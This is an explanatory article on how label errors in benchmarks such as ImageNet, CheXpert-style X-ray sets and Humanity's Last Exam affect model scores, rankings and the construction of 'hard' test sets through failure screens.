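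Fytas and colleagues conclude that image and report labels serve different purposes. Image labels are suited to testing whether a model detects what is visible in an X-ray, and report labels to testing whether its output matches the conclusion that guided the patient's care. The choice of labels matters when picking a model, because the model that ranked first for consolidation on the Cambridge image labels ranked 13th on the report labels.

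### Should labels keep the disagreement?

Researchers usually treat disagreement as error and average it out. A patient either has fluid around the lungs or doesn't, and a tired radiologist can miss it. If each of five radiologists is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. CheXpert's test labels come from such a vote. Sylolypavan and colleagues likewise define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should ideally be identical.

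As with ImageNet's pet ferrets, the calculation fails if the readers share a limitation, such as not knowing about a patient's fever. The method of combining opinions also matters. In the Cambridge study, accepting atelectasis whenever either reader reported it gave a kappa of about 0.90 against the senior radiologist's decisions. The Dawid-Skene method, which ReaL used for ImageNet, gave 0.23. Two readers provide little data for that method, but the result also suggests that in most of these disagreements, one reader had missed or dismissed a finding that the senior radiologist accepted.

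Others want labels to preserve uncertainty. Rafferty and Rajan argue that keeping uncertain labels is more faithful to clinical practice than forcing a yes or no. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) suggests that models that learn several plausible readings could offer doctors several possible diagnoses and recommend further tests. A majority vote discards the minority readings such a model would need. If three of five radiologists see an effusion in one X-ray and all five see it in another, both images get the same label, although a doctor might want a second scan for the first patient.

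Some evidence suggests that uncertain wording in a report helps predict whether a finding is present. Irvin and colleagues trained models that treated "uncertain" labels in different ways and tested them on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. For atelectasis, counting "uncertain" as present gave an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting it as absent. For consolidation, counting it as absent gave the better result, 0.932 compared with 0.899. Radiologists may therefore write "possible atelectasis" mostly when atelectasis is present and "possible consolidation" mostly when consolidation is absent. For cardiomegaly, treating "uncertain" as a third category worked best. The differences are modest for such a small test set, and the confidence intervals overlap.

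Neither view fits every disagreement. If a radiologist misses an effusion that they would see on a second look, the original label isn't worth keeping. Consultants 2 and 8 in Glasgow, by contrast, each rated patients fairly consistently but used the scale differently. Sylolypavan and colleagues think such differences may be clinically useful, and worry that even their learnable consensus loses them.

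Dataset makers could distinguish slips from real differences of opinion by showing annotators some cases twice and asking how confident they are in each answer. Sylolypavan and colleagues propose both for future studies. An annotator who changes their answer has probably made a slip, while two who disagree and each repeat their answers have a real difference of opinion. Dataset makers could also publish every annotator's label. Researchers could then see the individual labels, which can't be recovered from a majority vote, and still calculate the vote themselves.

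## What wrong test labels do to scores and rankings

Label errors in ImageNet have had surprisingly little effect on model rankings. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the errors they had found, the ranking of 34 published models barely changed. Scores are more sensitive to wrong labels. Multimodal language models, which take both images and text, score 5 to 6 percentage points higher with ReImageNet's labels, while models trained on ImageNet gain at most 1.2 points. Expert reviewers also checked every apparent mistake by a leading model from 2022 and judged that nearly half weren't mistakes.

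A more worrying claim is that large models outscore smaller ones partly because they reproduce ImageNet's errors. The best-known evidence is that the ranking reverses sharply on the corrected images alone, but this is probably due largely to how the researchers chose those images. Later relabellings support a different version of the claim, in which a model's size matters less than whether it was trained on ImageNet's labels.

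### From first place to 29th

Northcutt and colleagues compare original accuracy, which is test accuracy on the released labels, with corrected accuracy, which uses the labels that online workers chose instead. Corrected accuracy leaves out 1,488 images for which the workers rejected the original label or disagreed about it without settling on a single new one. Of the remaining 48,512 images, 1,428 (2.9%) have a corrected label.

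The 34 models came ready-trained from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras. On the 1,428 images alone, models that matched the original labels well tended to match the corrected ones badly:

| Model | Matches original label | Rank | Matches corrected label | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASNet (large) | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
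| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 13.2% | 21 | 72.6% | 5 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

These images make up 2.9% of the full set, too few to change the overall ranking. Correcting their labels raises ResNet-18's score on them by 76 points and NASNet's by 47. That 29-point difference adds up to only 0.9 points on the full set, where NASNet leads ResNet-18 by about 13 points.

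No model had trained on the validation images, so NASNet can't have memorised their labels. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that large models have more capacity to learn the systematic errors that the training and validation sets share. Alternatively, researchers may have tuned newer models until they did well on the validation set, and so favoured designs that reproduce its errors.

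### ResNet-18 against ResNet-50

Many real datasets are noisier than ImageNet, so the researchers simulated a higher error rate. They didn't add wrong labels. They removed correctly labelled images at random, which increased the share of images with a corrected label. If that share is N, then

corrected accuracy = N × (accuracy on the corrected images) + (1 − N) × (accuracy on the rest)

ResNet-18 does better on the corrected images and ResNet-50 does better on the rest, so ResNet-18 must overtake ResNet-50 at some noise level N. Northcutt and colleagues report that it does so at 9%, about 6 points above the starting value. Reaching 9% means removing more than two thirds of the correctly labelled images. Someone with only the original labels would not notice the change, because ResNet-50 stays ahead on those labels at every noise level.

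The 9% figure seems inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. In the table above, ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the corrected images. For the two models to tie at 9%, ResNet-50 could lead by only 0.9 points on the rest (0.09 × 8.7 / 0.91). But it leads by about 6 points on the whole validation set (76% to 70%), which would put the tie at around 40%. With the Keras ResNet-50, the tie would be at about 25%. Unless the simulation used different accuracies, a dataset would have to be much noisier than 9% for ResNet-18 to be the better choice.

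The simulation also assumes that the additional errors in a noisier dataset would resemble these 1,428 images, and these are an unusual group.

### How a ResNet-50 chose the images

The search algorithm flagged images whose labels didn't fit the predictions of a ResNet-50. A flagged image counted as correctable only if at least three of five workers chose the ResNet-50's top prediction as the label. The ResNet-50 would therefore score 0% on the original labels of the 1,428 correctable images and 100% on the corrected ones. Any model that makes similar predictions would also score better on the corrected labels, whether or not it had learned fewer label errors.

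Northcutt and colleagues don't list this among the possible causes, but their results fit it quite well and don't look like a simple effect of model size. The two copies of ResNet-50 have the same capacity, yet they rank 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. Neither is exactly the flagging model, which the researchers appear to have trained further on the validation set. Seven designs appear in both libraries, and for six of them the PyTorch copy ranks higher. ResNet-34 scores below both the smaller ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. AlexNet, a weak model from 2012, matches more of the wrong labels than ResNet-18 does and comes last on the corrected ones.

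Stricter voting doesn't solve the problem, because the corrected labels are still the flagging model's guesses. When the researchers required all five workers to agree, 468 images remained and the reversal persisted. On the same sample of flagged images, workers accepted the model's guess 24.7% of the time and expert reviewers accepted it 17.7% of the time.

A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, has the same weakness and far less data. A VGG model flagged the suspect labels, and VGG-11, one of the smaller VGG models, rose from 11th of 13 to first. Only 18 images had corrected labels, so each image accounted for 5.6 percentage points of accuracy.

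Volkov and colleagues provide a partial check, because their annotators relabelled the images without seeing the ResNet-50's predictions. They tested newer models on 1,398 of the correctable images. Under the workers' corrections, EVA-02, a strong model trained on ImageNet, scored 56.3%, slightly behind GPT-5.4's 57.3%. Under ReImageNet's labels for the same group, EVA-02 scored 69.8% and GPT-5.4 64.5%. The comparison is imperfect, because ReImageNet often allows several labels per image, sometimes including the original one, and excludes images with no valid class. Still, it suggests that the workers' corrections understated EVA-02's accuracy.

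### Models that learned the labelling habits

ReaL, the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues, gives better evidence because it covers nearly the whole validation set. They scored about 30 models on the original labels and again by ReaL accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's ReaL labels. Each additional point of original accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

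| | Original accuracy | ReaL accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| NASNet (large) | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

When models are scored against the ReaL labels instead of ImageNet's original ones, NASNet's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 6.5 points to 4.6, and Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L almost disappears. Noisy Student and BiT-L were two of the best models of 2020, and their predictions agree with ReaL more often than ImageNet's original labels do.

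The newer models may have learned labelling habits, but the slope could also be flatter because the images that good models still get wrong are unusually hard. That would slow progress under ReaL too. Beyer and colleagues therefore looked at images with more than one valid label, where a model has to predict which one ImageNet's makers recorded.

Picking at random among each image's valid labels would score 29.9% on the "desktop computer" images. Noisy Student scores 71.1%, and even VGG-16, a much older model, scores 60.0%. On the "convertible" images, which often also show a car wheel or a grille, random picking would score 73.0%, while Noisy Student scores 97.6%.

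The researchers compared models with the guesser on 253 classes where the guesser would score below 90%, leaving out animals that only specialists can tell apart. The best models beat the guesser across these classes as a group, but older models didn't always. For example, VGG-16 got 70.5% on "cucumber", where guessing would get 74.2%.

If the recorded object is usually the most prominent one, that would explain some of this, because a model that names the most prominent object will beat random guessing without having learned anything peculiar to ImageNet. But models also do better than chance on images where people consider the main object to be something other than the recorded one, so they must also be using other cues, such as the typical look of the photographs that a search for "desktop computer" returns.

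These habits concern incomplete labels, not wrong ones. A model that has learned them scores higher without recognising objects any better, which helps explain why gains on the original labels only partly carry over to ReaL.

Something similar may happen with language models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious answers in language-model benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The audit included reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have optimised it too heavily for that benchmark.

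### New scores under ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the 48,114 validation images that contain at least one ImageNet class. The last column below covers the 2,763 images for which they judged the original label wrong and found exactly one valid replacement.

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet labels | Change | Wrong original, one valid label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
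| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.11% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45.71% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 | 42.96% |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 36.30% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.58% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models. SigLIP2 learned to match images with captions from the web. EffNet-L2 and EVA-02 are supervised models, trained on ImageNet's own labels. The largest gain for any supervised model in the study was 1.2 points.

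The supervised models gain least because they have already learned which label the labelling process would record. ReImageNet accepts "desk" for a photograph originally labelled "computer mouse", so a language model that answers "desk" gains a point. A supervised model more likely predicts "computer mouse", and in that case its score doesn't change.

Wrong labels work differently, because a correction can also take credit away. If EVA-02 has learned to call pet ferrets "black-footed ferret", it matches the original label on those images and loses the point when someone corrects it. The published scores allow a rough calculation of how often this happens. There are 4,150 images whose original label is wrong but which have some other valid label. EVA-02's original accuracy is too high to explain unless it matched the wrong label on at least 1,372 of them, or 33%. It gave a ReImageNet label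 on about 1,396, so its gains and losses could nearly cancel out. (Some of the 1,372 may be images where the original label was right and ReImageNet is mistaken.)

The same calculation gives a minimum of 27% for EffNet-L2 and 11% for SigLIP2. It gives no minimum for the two language models, because they could have reached their low scores on the original labels without matching any wrong ones.

So a reversal appears on wrongly labelled images even when they weren't selected using a ResNet-50. EVA-02 ranks first of the ten models overall but last on the 2,763 images in the table's final column, where GPT-5.4 ranks first. But the split is between models that learned from ImageNet's labels and models that mostly didn't. Model size can't explain it in the way Northcutt's group proposed, because the language models are large.

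*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the group's earlier relabelling of 625 classes, found the same pattern with older models. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and the weakest language model, PaliGemma 2, gained 10.8, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. GPT-4o then trailed EVA-02 by 7.7 points instead of 13.7. These gains look larger than ReImageNet's partly because the earlier study counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid label, whereas ReImageNet leaves such images out.

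The new labels changed the order of the 13 models in that study only in the middle. EVA-02 and EffNet-L2 kept the top two places, and the five language models kept the bottom five. EfficientNetV2 dropped from third to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP2. Someone choosing among those three would have picked a different one under the new labels.

Part of the language models' remaining deficit comes from how Volkov and colleagues tested them. The models described each image in their own words, and software then matched the description to the nearest class name, which can put an accurate description in the wrong class.

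### When any valid label counts

Volkov and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with published accuracy figures from the past decade. The old test had one right answer per image, but in the new one the photograph labelled "computer mouse" has eight, and a model gets full credit for any of them. If the original label stays on the list, adding more labels cannot lower a score.

EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 score about the same however many valid labels an image has. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one valid label, 90.7% on images with two and 92.3% on images with six or more. Images with many labels have more right answers, but they tend to show complex scenes full of small objects, which are harder to recognise, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

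Guo used ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, to show how much the scoring rule can matter. Adding ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers raised the best model's score on the images taken from ImageNet from 62.5% to 70.5%. This rule still gives credit for matching an original label that is wrong. When Guo accepted only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image, and left out images with no such class, the score on the remaining images rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the model's answers that had been marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, but 13% of those that had been marked right were now marked wrong because they named things that weren't in the image.

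Most of the eight-point gain therefore came from the lenient rule. Rankings changed less than scores under the strict rule. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

Cropping the images is another way to restore a strict test. Volkov and colleagues made 38,628 crops, each as large as possible without including a second labelled object, so that each had a single annotated target. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on full images to 77.8% on these crops, and SigLIP2 fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The crops remove the advantage of having several acceptable objects to choose from, but they also remove context, and supervised models have trained on whole photographs. SigLIP2's lead of 0.14 points on the crops is therefore weak evidence that it recognises objects better.

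### Going through a model's remaining mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues examined the errors of one model, ViT-3B, to see which were real. The model's original accuracy was 89.5%. They used the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had reviewed in 2020, and accepted any label from that review. On this more lenient test, ViT-3B's accuracy was 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes.

Five of the researchers formed the review panel. For 221 of the mistakes, ViT-3B had given an answer that no model in the 2020 review had given, so nobody had judged it. All five panelists rated these answers and discussed every case where they disagreed. They then looked again at all the remaining mistakes.

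ViT-3B predicted "cab" for an image of a yellow car with no taxi sign. A panelist identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of taxis there with the same car model and style of number plate, and the panel accepted the prediction. The panel also had to decide whether an unbaked bagel counts as a bagel, because ViT-3B had predicted "bagel" for one.

The panel threw out 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, because the prediction was correct or unclear, or the recorded label was wrong or problematic. ViT-3B's error rate fell from 3.7% to 2.1% as a result.

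The other 378 mistakes were mostly confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. The panel rated about 41% of them as major, meaning someone who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, ViT-3B classified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Label errors therefore don't explain all of the best models' mistakes.

The panel then reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups. It gave 198 answers that the panel hadn't seen before, and 92 of them (46.5%) were correct or involved a problematic image. Its accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.6%.

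Comparisons between models can be misleading when reviewers have checked the new answers of only one. Greedy Soups' lead over ViT-3B grew from 0.2 to 0.7 points after the panel reviewed Greedy Soups' new answers, as reviewers had already done for ViT-3B. A new model will often be at a disadvantage until someone reviews its answers, and the disadvantage can be larger than the differences between the top models.

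The method can also overstate the accuracy of the models it covers. The panel reviewed only predictions that were originally scored as wrong, so it could hardly ever change a score from correct to wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a wrong label whenever every model they evaluated also predicted it. The 97.9% accuracy is therefore probably a little too high.

Faulty benchmark tasks can also affect the scores of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as fixing software. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated published scores on five agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, after removing tasks that an audit had flagged. Average scores rose on all five. Removing only the tasks with major flaws raised scores less, but the paper describes even those changes as large enough to matter when choosing between models.

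## Label errors in benchmarks built to be hard

When models score almost perfectly on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. This method also selects mislabeled examples, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set.

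This problem affects some released benchmarks but apparently not others. About a third of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label, while the labels in ImageNet-A, a similar benchmark, seem about as accurate as ImageNet's. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a question set for language models, suggest that roughly a quarter of its questions, and more than 40% of its physics questions, are faulty.

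### Why wrong labels survive

The survivors of a screen are the images it lets through. Their error rate depends on three other numbers:

error rate among survivors = overall error rate × share of wrong labels that survive / share of all images that survive

If only the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong are kept, 3.8% of the images remain. This filter keeps 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 21% of the images with wrong labels and 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889 = 1.7% of those with correct labels. An image with a wrong label is therefore about 12 times as likely to be kept as one with a correct label.

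At least one classifier predicted each of the other 79% of the wrong labels, so they did not survive. Many are probably systematic errors that the classifiers had learned, such as "black-footed ferret" for a pet ferret. A failure screen removes such errors and keeps the ones that models haven't learned.

Guo also applied the selection rules of two published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images. ImageNet-D's makers kept computer-generated pictures that four models misclassified. ImageNet-Hard's makers kept images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, misclassified in each of 324 zoomed crops. The last two columns below are calculated with the formula.

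| Screen | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label | Wrong labels that survive | Correct labels that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 25% | 28% | 63% | 20% |
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 53.6% | 16% | 1.7% |

Stricter screens remove correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones. Each time the number of surviving images halves, their error rate rises by a factor of about 1.34 if the builder adds more models, or 1.49 if the builder shows one model more views of each image. With more models, cutting the share of surviving images from 25% to 3.8% takes 2.7 halvings, which should raise the error rate from 28% to about 62% (28% × 1.34^2.7). The measured rate is 61%.

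Guo fitted this curve to screens of the same 66 classifiers, so a good match is expected there. But it also predicted the error rates for two other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. Zoomed crops are an exception, because the error rate rises more slowly with them. With so many crops, one will sometimes show an object that resembles the wrong label, and the model's prediction of that label is then counted as correct.

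The curve underestimates the problem on some other datasets. All 66 classifiers failed on 726 of the 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2. The curve predicted that 46% of these would have a wrong label, but an independent human relabelling found that 67% did. The strictest screens with Guo's most accurate CIFAR-10 models left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had a wrong label, even though only 0.8% of all CIFAR-10 test labels differ from the most common human answer.

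The best of these models misclassified only 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so very few correctly labelled images could remain after screening. This suggests that failure screens become less useful as models improve, because screening with a better model removes more of the correctly labelled images but removes a mislabelled one only if the model predicts the same wrong label.

A strict screen therefore works much like a search for label errors. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave the recorded label, then took as many from the bottom of the list as had survived the strictest screen. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% had also survived that screen. A benchmark builder may publish a test made of images that someone looking for label errors would send to reviewers.

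### How many survivors are really hard?

A correctly labelled survivor is not necessarily a hard image. ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision on 1,833 survivors. Of these, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so the classifiers may have named a different object from the recorded one. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

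Builders can keep the hard images that are correctly labelled and throw out the rest, but this takes human labels. Guo started with 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. On these, 36 other models had an average accuracy of 22%. According to both ReaL and ReImageNet, 444 of the images showed the labelled class and nothing else from ImageNet's list. The models' accuracy on those was 44%, twice as high, but the images were still hard. Only 8% of the images passed the check, so a builder who wants a large test has to start with a very large pool.

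### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images from seven datasets, about half of them from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched 5,646 images to their originals to look up what ReImageNet's annotators had seen in them. Of the 5,464 images with a clear verdict, 32% had no correct label among the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts.

The ImageNet-Hard paper reports removing 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimates that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong, though it doesn't describe how they were checked. It also accepts ReaL's labels as correct answers, but this had a limited effect because the original label is still the only accepted answer for 93% of the matched images. ReaL's raters had accepted no label for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of the full validation set.

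ImageNet-Hard's other images, such as sketches, had no relabelling to consult. One annotator labelled 200 of them without seeing any model's answer, could decide on 143, and found that 41% had a wrong label. The figure was 66% for photographs from ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects. ObjectNet's labels come from how the photographs were taken, so some of these objects may be correctly labelled but impossible to recognise.

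ImageNet-A was also built with a failure screen, which kept web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The same annotator labelled 200 of these photographs, reached a decision on 140, and found a wrong label on 10% of those (95% interval 5–16%). The interval includes both ImageNet's overall error rate of 11.1% and its 6.5% rate for the same classes. Guo concludes that the screen had no measurable effect on the released benchmark's error rate.

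There are two likely reasons why ImageNet-A did better. First, its models chose among 200 classes instead of 1,000. Suppose a photograph labelled "hare" shows a rabbit. If "rabbit" isn't on the list, the model will probably answer "hare", match the wrong label, and so remove the photograph from the benchmark. The shorter list also makes it easier to get correctly labelled images right. Guo replayed the rule on the 10,000 validation images of these classes:

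| Classes the model could choose | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label | Wrong labels that survive | Correct labels that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 6.9% | 28% | 30% | 5% |
| ImageNet-A's 200 | 2.3% | 24.1% | 9% | 2% |

The restriction removes about two thirds of the survivors of each kind, so the screen looks three times as strict but has about the same error rate. The curve, which depends only on strictness, predicted an error rate of 60%.

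An error rate of 24% is still much higher than 6.5%, so the shorter list can't be the whole explanation. The second reason is probably that people went through the remaining images and selected clear photographs of a single object. AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures, supports this explanation. It includes only questions that fooled models, but annotators also removed invalid ones. Guo called an answer disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators had given it. In AdVQA, 10.5% of answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary set of the same type. When Guo filtered VQA v2 with six models and no human selection, the share rose to 66%.

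The error rate for ImageNet-A is still uncertain. The annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors in a test, and correcting for this raises the estimate from 10% to 14%. In addition, 60 of the 200 photographs were too unclear to judge. Without the correction, the error rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 of those labels are right, to 37%, if they are all wrong.

Guo also asked two language models that can read images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for errors. Both models rejected the label on only 4.0% of 600 ImageNet-A photographs, and together they caught one of the 14 errors the annotator had found. On ImageNet images from strict screens, they caught 68% of the errors. An auditor who relies on such models should therefore first test them on the kind of image being audited.

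Wrong labels lower scores on ImageNet-Hard but have little effect on rankings, as with ImageNet itself. On a sample of 598 images from the whole benchmark, Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90. Most models lose a point on an image without a correct label, regardless of how good they are.

Conclusions about a type of model can be more sensitive to label errors. "Effective robustness" is how much better a model does on an unusual test than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts. For 22 models trained to match images and text, the figure on ImageNet-Hard went from −3.7 to +2.1 points after correction. However, many of the corrected labels came from the two language models, which chose among classes that another image-text model had partly suggested. On the ImageNet half, where people supplied the corrections, the figure stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4.

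### Minimum error counts for six derived datasets

Volkov and colleagues estimated a minimum number of label errors in six datasets that borrow ImageNet's classes, because relabelling every such dataset would be a huge job. They used the answers of two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes. A label is suspect if both models give the same answer and it differs from the label.

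The models sometimes agree on a wrong answer, so the researchers used ReImageNet's labels to measure how often this happens on ImageNet's validation set, and found a rate of 4.74%. On ImageNet-V2, the models agreed on 6,801 images, and their shared answer differed from the recorded label on 11.15% of those. If the models are again wrong on 4.74%, the remaining 6.41%, or 436 images, must be label errors. For datasets with fewer classes, the researchers measured the models' error rate on those classes only.

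| Dataset | Contents | Shared answer differs from label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Minimum errors | Share of dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs like ImageNet's | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, toys and other renditions | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 | 1.5% |
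| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | Animals | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 | 2.2% |

The method ignores every image on which the two models disagree, which keeps its counts of label errors low. But the counts are minimums only if the models' shared answers are wrong no more often on the new images than on ImageNet's. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that models misclassify, and for sketches, which look quite unlike most photographs. If the two models share more mistakes on these images, the method counts those mistakes as label errors.

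Incomplete labels could also inflate the counts. ReImageNet accepts any of an image's valid labels, so if an ImageNet image shows a mouse and a desk, models can name either and be marked correct. If a derived dataset records only the mouse and the models agree on "desk", their answer counts as a label error.

On datasets derived from ImageNet, the models' shared answers differ from the labels 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet itself. Volkov and colleagues conclude that these datasets inherit ImageNet's errors and amplify them. The ratio is highest for ImageNet-A, but its harder images could explain this equally well. Still, the minimum of 5.8% for ImageNet-A is compatible with the 10% that Guo's annotator found.

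### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, written by experts to test language models. Its labels are the answers in the answer key. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question could be included only if leading models failed it. Human reviewers then looked at the question, but they didn't have to verify the answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

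This method keeps questions when the models' answers don't match the answer key, then checks the key only weakly. It may let through a larger share of errors than the same screen does on ImageNet. Only 21% of ImageNet's wrong labels remained after screening with 66 classifiers, because classifiers learn many of those labels from the training set and reproduce them. A model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key on a new question, so nearly all the wrong keys remain.

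Suppose, for example, that a benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail. If 4% of the submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models fail all of these but only 15% of the sound questions, the benchmark keeps 4% + 0.15 × 96% = 18.4% of the submissions. Of the questions it keeps, 4 / 18.4, or 22%, have a wrong key.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading.

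Phan and colleagues report lower figures, with expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole set and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough for a question to count as disputed. So part of the gap between FutureHouse and the exam's makers may come from how they count, as with ImageNet's error rates. Phan and colleagues also introduced HLE-Rolling, a version they can revise after release.

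The most thorough revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, with help from models that attempted each question eight times. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

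The published scores give a better idea of how many revisions matter. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 percentage points on all the text-only questions, from 33.4% to 43.3%, and by 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed, from 14.4% to 52.5%. If the changed questions account for the entire overall gain, they make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table.

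The scores also suggest that many of the faulty questions weren't especially hard. GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of them correctly after revision, but only about 40% of the questions whose wording and answer had stayed the same. We would expect this if the faulty questions had passed the screen because their answer keys were wrong, rather than because they were difficult. But the revisers had seen models' answers and may have favoured them when deciding which answer was correct.

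Some corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts text and a better model accepts or rejects each piece. One benchmark question is how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The revised answer is 100% of the time, which is true of the algorithm but not necessarily of the hardware.

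### Physics questions

The error rate appears to be higher in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions in their own subfields from several benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had got wrong on every attempt. They decided whether the fault lay with the question or its answer key, the software that compared the answers, or the model.

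| Benchmark | Questions tested | Always marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Grading error | Model's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Choosing questions that a model always gets wrong is a failure screen. If someone had released those 98 physics questions as a harder exam, 88% of its questions would have been faulty. The 86 faulty questions make up 43% of all 202, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the questions that the model sometimes got right.

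The other three benchmarks use questions taken from existing exercises and exams, or questions of similar difficulty, and their minimum error rate is 13–26%. The failure screen may explain much of this difference, but original research-level questions are also harder to write and check than textbook exercises.

Grading errors are distinct from label errors because they can occur even when the answer key is right. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the key gives √6P/18 and a model answered P/(3√6). These are the same number, but the grading software gave the model no credit. Some questions also have no unique answer. One question in CritPt, another physics benchmark, asks for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two results differ by a factor of four.

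After the researchers removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. It had roughly 95 correct answers out of 202 before and 91 out of 116 after, so the increase comes from removing questions. The comparison may also favor GPT-5.6-Sol, because the researchers could remove a question only if that model had failed it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to only 75.7%.

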